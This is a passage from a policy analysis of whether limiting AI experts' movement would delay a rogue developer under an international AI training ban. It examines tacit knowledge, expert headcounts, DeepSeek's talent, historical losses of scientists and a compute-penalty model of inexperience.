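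The experiment tests whether a model notices that an unstated assumption no longer holds. This matters in engineering too, for example when somebody copies a setting from an earlier run to a machine it doesn't suit. But the experiment used one puzzle, a tiny human sample, and models that are now long out of date. Collins and Thorne expected later models to get the puzzle right once people had discussed it in print, and said in advance that this would not mean the models had become cleverer. Almost no later success on the same puzzle could therefore count as evidence against their view.

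Their broader claim, that models fail on any new kind of question, is hard to reconcile with agents that broke a six-year-old record twice in a month. They make an exception for fields in which everyone agrees on the procedures and progress means solving many well-defined puzzles. Factoring large numbers may be such a field. Parts of AI training, such as splitting a model efficiently across chips, probably fit this description too, but dealing with loss spikes that nobody can explain does not.

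The argument about conversation is stronger. The newest training methods circulate inside a few companies, and a model that anyone can download has presumably not learned from their internal discussions. It will know the craft only as people last described it publicly. This would matter little to a rogue developer trying to match an older model, but more to one trying to pass the frontier. The barrier would be lower for anyone who stole a company's internal records, since so much of the work is written down. Collins and Thorne themselves count emails and text messages between colleagues as a continuation of conversation.

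In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested what a model can learn from such traces. They used written conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They gave 320 of these to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking as a list of steps. The comparison guide was a three-step framework that earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with four expert tutors. People who had never tutored mathematics then read one of the two guides, or neither, and wrote their own replies to children's mistakes.

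On a ten-point scale, novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The framework from the interviews cut the gap to 0.43 points. With the list GPT-4o drew from the conversations, novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, which is well within the margin of error. When GPT-4o wrote a guide without seeing any conversations, the guide did no better than the interview framework. The model's advantage therefore came from examples of experts at work, not from what it had already learned.

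This is good evidence that a model can put into words something that experts do but fail to mention. However, the improvement over the interview framework was modest and mainly in how caring the replies were, because the model's list told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate a sample of replies as a check. And a tutor's reply is short and fully written down, whereas much of an engineer's work during a training run is looking at a graph and deciding to change nothing. Still, some records of such work exist, such as Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, and a model could study them in the same way.

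Biologists have had a similar argument for longer, because many safety assessments assumed that unwritten laboratory skill would keep amateurs from doing dangerous work. Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject that assumption in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND publication. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model can give guidance in words on each. They cite a man with no scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry, largely from the internet. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory procedure and judged the guidance accurate.

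Those conversations did not test whether a beginner could turn accurate guidance into a successful experiment. The gap between guidance and execution is narrower in AI training because nearly all the work happens on a computer, so an agent can do the next step itself instead of talking a beginner through it. If Brent and McKelvey are even partly right about biology, where people need trained hands, unwritten skill is probably a weaker barrier in AI training.

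Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" in a sense unrelated to conversation. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) adopts Martin Davies's definition of it as rules that a system does not store in readable form but that still cause its behaviour. Budding describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. This suggests that several of the model's answers depended on the same internal structure, and that it had not just memorised a sentence. Budding considers such evidence convincing but preliminary.

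Collins and Budding can both be right, since he is asking where knowledge comes from and she is asking what form it takes inside a model. But her sense of the term matters for diffusion, because if a model's weights contain unwritten rules for training other models, anyone who has the weights can copy those rules in minutes, even if nobody can put them into words.

### What a ban could still withhold

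If this view is right, governments should worry less about whom a rogue developer hires than about which AI models it can run. How much they could limit its access to those models depends on whether companies have kept the weights private.

A company can withdraw a closed model or refuse to serve a customer, but selective refusal has not worked well. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, yet Chinese companies bought it through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic closed. Withholding a model from the general public seems to work better. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further distillation campaigns by seven laboratories in China, all aimed at models on general sale. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers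 only to selected users. It can only report attempts it notices, but the contrast suggests that a ban could cut off most access to closed models by ending their public sale. A ban couldn't recover the answers distillers have already collected, or the transcripts resellers have saved and sold.

A ban could not recall open-weight models either. People all over the world have copies on their own machines, and no government could find them all. Anthropic warned in February that once a company openly releases a distilled model, the model's abilities spread beyond any single government's control. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones. If a ban began now, a rogue developer could therefore keep using agents about as capable as the best public models of mid-2026.

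A project that used AI agents in place of experts would still need chips to run them. A small cluster might run enough agents to advise a team and debug its code, but running thousands at once would take many chips. A project hiding from the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose would have to divide its few chips between running agents and training its own model, so limits on chips would also limit how far agents could make up for missing experts.

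Governments have the most control over what companies release in the future. Each more capable open-weight model released before a ban permanently increases the help available to a rogue developer afterwards. A coalition that expects to need a ban would therefore have a reason to restrict such releases well before the ban begins.

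## How many people have the know-how, and whether teams or individuals hold it

Rao's estimate of a couple of hundred experts and the much larger estimate by Scher and colleagues cover different groups. Some people have led a large pretraining run, many more could run one part of such a project, and still more could learn to do so within a year.

### Three ways of counting

AI companies do not publish how many of their staff can train a model. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay in the AI development newsletter Interconnects, points out that most employees of the leading companies do other work, so total headcounts are a poor substitute. Author lists on technical papers are a better guide, although companies differ in whom they credit.

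The total also depends on how many developers one includes. The charts in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) and its follow-up, *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), compare the start-up's open-weight models with models from eleven other developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Xiaomi. Adding Thinking Machines itself, Meta and Amazon makes 14. That count leaves out some serious developers, such as ByteDance and Mistral.

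DeepSeek's papers give some idea of how many people lead a project. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reports that the company named four "core contributors" to a coding model in 2024 and 18 to R1 in 2025. OpenAI's core team for GPT-3 had 25 people. If each of the 14 developers has between 4 and 25 people who have led a large run, the total is between 56 and 350.

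More people could run one part of the work, such as preparing the data or keeping the cluster going. At DeepSeek, 81 people contributed to at least four of the company's first five papers, which suggests lasting involvement. A higher estimate is about 270. About three-quarters of the people listed on the V3 report worked in research and engineering, while most of the others annotated data or handled business and compliance. If the same share holds for the 356 people DeepSeek had credited by April 2026, about 270 of them worked in research and engineering. OpenAI credited a similar number, 265, on the system card for o1, a document about the model's abilities and safety.

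The people who could learn the work within a year are harder to count. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* counts 25,677 authors at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Many of them study subjects far from language models, so the lower figure below is based on a guess that one in five could learn to handle part of a large training run. The upper figure includes all of them, which is too many, but the total also leaves out the many good engineers who never publish.

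| Definition | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Has led a large pretraining run | 14 developers × 4 to 25 people | 56 to 350 |
| Could run one part of it | 14 developers × 81 to 270 people | about 1,100 to 3,800 |
| Could learn to within a year | 20% to 100% of 25,677 people | about 5,000 to 26,000 |

The first two ranges rely heavily on DeepSeek, and the leading American companies may well use more people. On the other hand, someone who has worked for two developers can be counted twice. Under a stricter definition of the frontier that includes only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the number of leaders falls to between 12 and 75.

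So "a few hundred people" is about right for those who have led a training run, but much too low for those who could do a useful share of the work. The larger groups matter most if a rogue developer only wants to repeat what others have documented. Interconnects estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Its example is Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that more than twenty people at Ai2 developed over four months in 2024, while two to four focused engineers could apply a similar recipe. Pretraining is harder to repeat than post-training, and someone with no experienced colleagues and few chips to practise on would learn much less in a year.

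### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

DeepSeek shows how much of this expertise can grow outside the country that leads the field. Zegart and Johnston tried to reconstruct the careers of the 223 people credited on the five papers that the company published between January 2024 and February 2025. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records the institutions listed on each author's publications, and found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201.

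Of those 201 people, 197 (98 percent) had been affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point, and 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Only 49 (24 percent) had ever been affiliated with an American institution, in most cases for a single year. Zegart and Johnston also identified a "key team" of 31 people who had contributed to all five papers. OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of these, of whom 14 had spent time outside China and eight had been in the United States.

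The key team had research experience. Their median citation count was 501, compared with 338 for the researchers listed on OpenAI's o1 system card. But citations measure published research, so they do not show whether anyone had run a large training job before joining DeepSeek.

Some of the career histories are probably wrong. The list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, several drug companies and a maker of fuel cells, which suggests that OpenAlex sometimes merged the records of different people with the same name. Such errors tend to add false foreign affiliations, so the true share of researchers who had worked only in China may be higher than the study found.

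Stanford's Hoover Institution, which published the study, updated it in June 2026 to add two more papers. The number of authors grew from 223 to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions and 80 had some American tie. The key team, now defined as the people named on all seven papers, still had 31 members. These should be the same 31 people as before, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. DeepSeek seems to have kept a stable core while adding many other people, although being named on a paper doesn't prove that someone still works there.

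This limits what one country could achieve alone. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, suggested that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by stopping about 50 researchers from returning to China, though he did not endorse the idea. These researchers were more cited than their colleagues, so losing them might have hurt the company more than losing the same number of other staff. But 20 of the 28 key team members with known affiliations had no American ties. The researchers with American ties had been spread across 65 institutions in 26 states, and most had left after a year. American officials would have had to identify them before anyone knew they would matter.

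The United States and China together could reach far more of the experts. Of the 14 developers in the count above, eight are American and six are Chinese. The wider pool is less concentrated. The Carnegie Endowment found that 41 percent of the NeurIPS authors worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, which leaves a quarter, or about 6,400 people, in other countries. China is also keeping more of its graduates. Among the authors who took their first degree in China, 69 percent worked there in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022.

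### How often experts change employer

Well-known researchers change employers often. Luke Metz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in 2026, then joined Meta that August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. 凤凰网's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion to get him back, and that he left again for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return. By August, Thinking Machines had lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

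We can't estimate a turnover rate from these cases, because journalists write about famous people who leave and rarely about engineers who spend years maintaining one company's clusters. Some groups do stay together, such as DeepSeek's key team.

When an expert moves, the new employer gains know-how, but the old one usually keeps most of it because the expert's former colleagues still work there. The expert then teaches new colleagues, who may leave in turn. A move can therefore increase the number of organizations that have the know-how. Still, Axios notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and cause teams to lose institutional knowledge.

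Many of the moves in 2026 brought the know-how to few new organisations, because they were between companies that could already train frontier models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the pretraining team at Anthropic, which already knew how to pretrain, though he may have brought some ideas it lacked. New start-ups, by contrast, add to the number of organisations with the know-how. In August, four senior Google researchers, including its chief scientist Jeff Dean, left to found Discovery Loop, which plans to automate scientific research and engineering. Discovery Loop now has people who know how to train a frontier model, whether or not it trains one.

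### What one person can bring

An expert who changes jobs brings only part of what the old team could do because, as the podcast host Alessio Fanelli pointed out, a developer needs several kinds of expert. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, thinks that the work on many frontier models is split among semi-isolated teams for the network's design, the pretraining data, the machines and post-training, but doubts that it divides so neatly. The best way to filter the data, for example, may depend on what the post-training team wants the model to do. Somebody has to understand these connections, and that understanding resembles the transactional knowledge that Sims describes in weapons laboratories.

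According to an Interconnects essay, a company can add people to collect data or write tests, but it apparently cannot spread the final decisions about a model's design and data over a larger group. The core modelling teams at successful companies therefore stay small even as the companies grow. The essay also describes organisations that do a lot of good research but cannot combine it into a leading model. Leaders may impose a technical choice that the experiments do not support, or staff may fight to get their own contributions into the model.

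On this account, a few people hold the most important knowledge, but they can use it only in an organisation that gives them reliable results and acts on their decisions. A rogue developer might therefore get most of what it needed by recruiting a dozen colleagues from the same company at once. Discovery Loop's founders are a good example of such a group, since 凤凰网's *谷歌AI梦之队出走，市值暴跌2000亿美元* (2026) reports that their specialties range from large models to computing system design.

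### Laboratories built around hired experts

Several organisations have tried to buy their way to the frontier by hiring people who had already been there.

| Organisation | Began | Resources | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | Computing clusters among the largest in the world | Grok 4.5, competitive with leading models by July 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Billions of dollars from investors | No public model by July 2025 |
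| Meta's superintelligence group | Mid-2025 | $15 billion for the initial effort | The Muse family of models, announced in September 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Early 2025 | Enough compute for a run of about 10^25 operations | Inkling, released in July 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Four senior Google researchers | Too early to judge |

Thinking Machines is the most informative case because it published the size of its model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company with several former colleagues. About a year and a half later it released Inkling, which uses 41 billion parameters per token. The company pretrained the model on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, eleven times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

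Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling was not the strongest model available, even among open-weight ones. It did well, though, when people judged web applications without knowing which model had built them. Inkling scored 1,257, just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,260 and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 1,271, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 led with 1,333. This is a single test, which Inkling's own developer chose to publish. Still, a group of veterans took less than two years to build a new organisation that could train a model of this kind. Metz and another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left before the release, so the company evidently did not depend on either of them.

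Meta's group had far more money. Frazier puts the cost of the initial effort at $15 billion, which included bringing in Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead it. Meta has since adopted a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States on developing superintelligence, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Some of the recruits soon left. Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reports that Tulloch, who had joined from Thinking Machines and was among the industry's best-paid employees, stayed until Meta launched Muse, then resigned.

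The results look modest for that price. In early December the best open-weight model came from Moonshot AI, a much smaller company than Meta. Interconnects has suggested that Meta had excellent people and resources but had not yet found a way to use them well. If so, hiring more stars was the wrong way to fix the problem, or at least a slow way.

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest of these to judge. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it and raised billions of dollars, but Frazier observed in July 2025 that it had shown the public little besides a sparse website. Its chief executive then left for Meta. The company had said from the start that it would not sell products before it reached superintelligence, so the absence of a public model does not mean it failed to train one.

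If a few individuals held most of the know-how, their former employers should suffer when they leave. Google's recent lag is not evidence of this, because it began before Shazeer's departure could have had an effect. Five days after he announced he was leaving, Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind, some question if the lab can*, reported that the company's models no longer held the top places on leaderboards and that it was releasing them more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI. Shazeer may have left partly because Google was falling behind.

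These cases suggest that a group of experienced people can rebuild the ability to train large models in a new place within a year or two, and can survive losing some of its best-known members. DeepSeek's case suggests that a capable group can also form without hiring many people from the leading companies. Neither pattern fits well with the idea that the know-how depends on particular individuals.

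### Separating people from money and compute

At each of these organisations, other things changed along with the hiring of experts. Investors funded Murati and Sutskever because of who they were, and the money bought chips. Computing power also attracts experts, according to Axios, which reports that top researchers care a lot about access to it when they choose an employer. Experts and plentiful chips therefore tend to end up in the same places, as they did among the developers that matched GPT-3.

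There is no clear case of a new laboratory with a famous team and very few chips, or of one with plenty of chips and nobody who had trained a large model. Meta comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because it already had a lot of compute when it hired its new team, but it also increased its spending and reorganised the work at the same time. Release dates are also a poor measure of progress, because a company may hold back a finished model for commercial or safety reasons.

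A confidential survey of staff at several laboratories would help. Researchers could ask how many colleagues could have taken over each part of the last training run, how long recent recruits took before others trusted them with important decisions, and how many people would have to leave one team before the next run was in serious trouble. Nuclear weapons designers gave MacKenzie and Spinardi answers of this sort in interviews, but nobody seems to have collected them systematically for AI. Researchers should ask people about their colleagues rather than themselves, since many would overestimate how hard they are to replace.

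Tracking what new teams achieve with a known amount of compute would be a more objective test. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers a way to do this by separating a model's performance into the effects of compute, industry-wide progress, methods particular to one developer, and a remainder specific to the model. The study found that some developers have a lasting advantage of their own. This advantage was less evident at the frontier than in smaller models that perform well for the compute they used, the kind a rogue developer with few chips would have to build.

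The same method could compare the first few models from each new laboratory. If individuals hold the know-how, a start-up of veterans should use compute about as efficiently as their former employers from its first model. If teams hold it, the first model should be less efficient, and later ones should improve even without new recruits. Thinking Machines may have improved in this way. Two weeks after Inkling, it released a smaller model with similar performance and less than a third as many active parameters. However, the smaller model could have learned from Inkling's outputs, which would explain the gain without any growth in the team's skill. A proper test would also need new teams without veterans, and they would have to disclose how much compute they used, which most developers keep private.

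## How much delay the loss of experts would cause

No government has stopped AI experts from working for a rogue developer, so nobody knows how much delay this would cause. But other fields have lost experts suddenly, through persecution, early death and assassination, and economists have measured some of the damage. The results depend a lot on whether they looked at a university department or the wider field, since a department can suffer for a long time from a loss that the field makes up within five years. Neither result shows how much later a particular project would finish.

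### Departments and collaborators

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these events to compare how losing scientists and losing buildings affected university departments. Neither loss depended much on the quality of a department's research, so the loss itself probably caused later changes in the department's output.

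When a department lost a tenth of its scientific talent, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations at first and stayed lower in the long run. Losing a tenth of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

Bombed laboratories are a poor guide to how well a rogue developer would cope without AI chips, so they don't show that experts would be harder to replace than chips. Basic laboratory equipment is easy to replace because anyone can buy it, as Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) explain in *The returns to physical capital*, but nobody could freely buy AI chips under a ban.

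The damage to departments seems to have lasted partly because of recruitment. Waldinger found that losing star scientists did much more harm than losing others, because stars attract other successful scientists. In an earlier working paper, *Peer effects in science* (2009), he studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany. Losing good colleagues in their own department did not make them less productive, but losing a co-author of average quality reduced their productivity by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry.

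These findings suggest that departments declined mainly because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and then struggled to attract good successors, not because the remaining physicists lost their skills. A well-known expert who joined a rogue developer might likewise persuade others to follow, so keeping that one person out could prevent several hires.

The early deaths of star scientists give a similar estimate for collaborators. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They had an average of 47 co-authors each on medical school faculties. The paper compared these co-authors with similar co-authors of stars who had not died, and found that a star's death caused a lasting 5 to 8 percent drop in a co-author's quality-adjusted output. If a project's output fell by 8 percent, two years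 of work would take about two months longer.

The pattern of losses suggests that the co-authors missed the star's ideas more than the star's practical skills. Those who worked on similar topics to the star suffered more than those who worked on different ones. Recent and close collaborators suffered only slightly more than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. It should have been large if the main problem were a gap in an ongoing team. However, the study covered established faculty and left out the students and junior researchers in the stars' own laboratories. They learn most from working beside an expert, so the study is weak evidence about what happens when an apprenticeship ends early.

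### Fields

A field can do well even while a star scientist's collaborators do badly. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61. They used software to sort papers into small subfields by topic, then compared 3,076 subfields in which one of these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had not died.

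After a star's death, collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had been responsible for only about 11 percent of the activity, so a modest increase among everyone else was enough to make up for the loss within five years. (The fall of 20.7 percent is larger than the 5 to 8 percent in the earlier study partly because it counts only papers in the star's own subfield, and some collaborators presumably moved to other topics.)

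The additional papers were unusually good. The number among the most-cited 1 percent for their year rose by about 38 percent. Most of the authors came from outside the subfield and drew on different literature. The stars apparently hadn't used formal power to keep them out, since in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 had sat on government grant panels and only three had edited journals. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

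This result suggests that restricting a few famous people might not slow AI research in general, because others might take their place and have better ideas. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where costly equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Frontier training is much more like particle physics than like most biology, because an outsider needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model, while a biologist who changes topic can usually keep the same laboratory. The result probably applies better to the search for new methods, since many useful ideas have needed only one good machine.

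### The completion date of a weapons programme

The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists is the closest recent case of a government trying to delay a project by removing its experts. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six scientists killed before the war of June 2025, most of them in 2010–2012 or 2020. It judges that these losses disrupted Iran's nuclear programme in the short term but that Iran could manage them in the long term.

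During the war Israel killed many more at once, and the Institute thought recovery might be far harder and take far longer. One reason it gave, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*, was that in a programme so worried about leaks, probably only a few people fully understood the latest work and how the parts were meant to fit together. A secret AI project would have the same weakness, because dividing up the work to make leaks less harmful also makes the project more dependent on the few people who know the whole.

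Others expected Iran to replace the people it had lost. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had employed some of them, said that filling the gap would take time but was possible. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat and expert on non-proliferation, told reporters that blueprints still existed and that the next generation of doctoral students would "eventually figure it out", according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by TRT World, thought the programme had employed "hundreds or more likely thousands of scientists and technicians". If so, Israel killed only a small fraction of them, though probably an important one.

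Estimates of the delay to Iran's whole nuclear programme varied widely. *Will Iran Get the Bomb?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Pentagon and Israeli officials put it at up to two years, while another American intelligence assessment suggested that Iran could resume enriching uranium within months. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites an Israeli government estimate of "many years". These estimates also measure different things, because a country can enrich uranium long before it has a weapon.

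None of the estimates separates the effect of killing scientists from that of bombing enrichment plants. The Soviet and British bomb programmes have the same problem, because their timing depended on the supply of nuclear material as well as on design skill. CSIS also points out that a weapon requires a political decision. If Iran's leaders had not decided to build one, a technical delay might not have changed the date.

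More recent assessments still credit Iran with expertise. ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear* (2026) reports that in July former Israeli officials listed expertise, enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges among the things Iran would need in order to rebuild. In November, the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that the strikes had caused a significant delay but that Iran still had the resources to rebuild. The former officials and Asculai were all worried about the programme's recovery, so they had little reason to play down what Iran had left. Still, their judgement fits the observation in Agahi's *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (2026) that nobody can dismantle knowledge the way they can dismantle a warhead or a centrifuge.

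### What inexperience costs in compute

In all these cases, the organisations had already learned from the experts they lost, and the experts' colleagues, students and notes remained. A rogue developer might never have had such experts, so its disadvantage could be larger than the studies of dead and dismissed scientists suggest.

Ben Cottier, who studied how other developers caught up with GPT-3, proposed a simple way to put a price on inexperience. His model works out how large a final training run a developer can afford:

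compute for the final run = (budget ÷ list price of compute) × U ÷ (K × D)

U is hardware utilisation, the average share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the team achieves. K is the total compute the project uses divided by the compute for its final run, so it rises when the team needs more experiments or has more failures. D is the share of the list price that the developer pays. Cottier calls U ÷ (K × D) the talent factor, because a better team should get more speed out of its chips and waste fewer runs. But D mostly reflects whether a developer owns or rents its chips, so an estimate of the value of skill should leave it out.

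Cottier gave examples of teams trying to replicate GPT-3 in 2022. In the expert case, U is 0.5 and K is 2. He thought only the top companies could manage this, since a K of 2 means knowing almost exactly how to succeed at the first attempt. In the newcomer case, U is 0.3 and K is 5, which he thought four people could achieve with a combined two years of full-time experience with models of a few billion parameters. Without D, the experts score 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 and the newcomers score 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06, so the penalty, P, is 0.25 ÷ 0.06, or about 4.2.

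So the newcomers need about 4.2 times as much compute as the experts to produce the same model. Running the chips more slowly accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and extra experiments and failures for a factor of 2.5.

At least one real team, EleutherAI, did much better than the newcomers in this example. Two people did most of the work of training its 20-billion-parameter model. The team achieved a U of 0.38 and spent about two-thirds of its compute on the final run, which makes K about 1.5. Its score was therefore 0.25, as good as the expert case. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that this was exceptional. The team had already learned a lot from training smaller models of the same type, and had probably been a bit lucky. Its model was also much smaller than GPT-3. But the result suggests that practice on small models, which many people have, can remove much of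 the penalty.

The penalty could also be much larger. A researcher at an AI company told Cottier that a team learning to develop such a model from scratch might need ten times as much compute for its experiments as for the final run. If K is about 10 and U is still 0.3, the penalty is about 8.3.

### From compute to time

A developer that cannot afford the penalty today may afford it later, because the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their example, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The fall came partly from cheaper chips and partly from better methods.

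Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This is close to a threefold reduction each year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly reduction at about sixfold. Preliminary work that Pilz and colleagues cite found slower rates, with the compute halving every 10 to 25 months, or falling 2.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

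If *g* is the factor by which the required compute falls each year, then after *t* years it has fallen by a factor of *g*^t. The newcomers catch up with what the experts could have done at the start when *g*^t equals P, so the delay in years is

t = ln P ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a penalty of 4.2, the delay is about 1.3 years if *g* is 3 and about 0.8 years if *g* is 6. If a ban cut *g* to 1.2, it would be nearly 8 years.

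The table also includes a penalty of 2.5, from a case Cottier placed between the other two. In that case, the team includes four engineers with at least a year's experience each, U is 0.4, and K is 4.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Some experience (P = 2.5) | Newcomers (P = 4.2) | Learning from scratch (P = 8.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 0.5 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| Threefold | 0.8 years | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
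| 1.2-fold | 5.0 years | 7.8 years | 11.6 years |

Nobody has measured the figure of 1.2. It is based on the assumption that a ban would stop nearly all work on better methods, and that the compute needed would therefore fall by only about 17 percent a year.

The same lack of skill would therefore delay a developer much longer under a ban that also stopped research than in a race, where other people's discoveries soon make up for inexperience. This suggests that controls on experts and limits on research would support each other. Controls on experts might also lower *g* directly, since many of those experts would otherwise be improving the methods.

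Progress in chips also shortens the delay. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, an increase of about 1.4-fold a year. If methods improved threefold a year, a developer that could keep buying the newest chips would make up a 4.2-fold penalty in about one year instead of 1.3. A ban that closed chip factories would remove this benefit.

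### More chips, or more time with the same chips

A developer that can obtain 4.2 times as much compute can cancel the penalty without waiting for better methods. It could buy or steal more chips, or run the chips it has for 4.2 times as long.

The second option matters because the formula assumes that the developer can use only a fixed amount of compute. This is reasonable for a company that rents chips on a fixed budget, or for a secret project that expects inspectors to find it within a few months, but not for a state that owns its chips and can hide them for years. For such a state, the delay is the extra time its chips would have to run.

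Suppose a rogue developer wants to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. An Nvidia H100 chip has a theoretical top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. The following times are based on Cottier's expert and newcomer cases and include all the experiments before the final run.

| H100 chips | Experts | Newcomers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
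| 10,000 | 5 days | 19 days | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 46 days | 193 days | 5 months |
| 100 | 15 months | 5.3 years | 4 years |

The top row shows that wasted compute would barely delay a developer with 10,000 chips, although the schedule itself is unrealistic because no team could prepare data and interpret its experiments in five days. With 1,000 chips, the delay is about five months, even if methods do not improve. The figure of nearly 8 years therefore applies only to a developer that cannot run its chips for longer.

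With only 100 chips, losing the experts delays a project by about four years. Personnel controls are therefore most useful against developers that have few chips, as long as the ban keeps them from getting more. The extra running time also gives other governments longer to find the project. A cluster that runs for 193 days instead of 46 uses electricity and needs repairs for more than four times as long.

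### What the estimate leaves out

Cottier chose his numbers to illustrate what level of skill a given budget would require. He was 70 percent confident that his model was broadly right, allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the compute and the skill required. Public software and training logs have improved a lot in the four years since, which should reduce the penalty for a developer repeating documented work. But frontier models now also need large-scale reinforcement learning, which Cottier's model does not cover and about which developers have published less.

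Another problem with K is that it combines mistakes with research. DeepSeek and other leading developers spend much more on experiments than on final runs because they are looking for new methods, not because they are inexperienced. K is a fair measure of inexperience only when two teams are trying to produce the same model, so the estimate applies better to a developer that wants to match an existing model than to one that wants to surpass it.

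The model includes compute but not the time people spend learning, though Cottier noted that the newcomers would probably need many more hours of work than an experienced team. A team might spend six months learning to run its cluster before it wasted a single large run, which would add six months to the delays in the tables. What the team learned would also help with later models. By its third model, it might have little of its original penalty left, so it would be wrong to apply a factor of 4.2 again for each new model. Meta's replication of GPT-3 took about 78 days from start to finish, which suggests that a company with good engineers may not need long to learn, though some of Meta's staff had relevant experience.

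Some teams would fail altogether. A team may never find the fault that is ruining its runs, or its government may lose patience, but the model assumes that a newcomer always succeeds after wasting enough compute. Other teams would finish with a worse model than their compute should have produced. Hugging Face's seeding bug did not crash the run or slow the chips, and if nobody had noticed it, U and K would have looked normal. Pilz and colleagues also caution that plenty of compute does not guarantee a powerful model.

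A better version of the model would therefore include the quality of the AI system that the newcomers train. If mistakes with the data and settings meant that experts could have matched that system with half the compute, the penalty would double from 4.2 to 8.3, and the delay at a threefold yearly improvement would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 years.

AI agents could raise U and lower K, so 4.2 may be too high for a developer with good agents, even if it was right in 2022.

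### Measurements that would improve it

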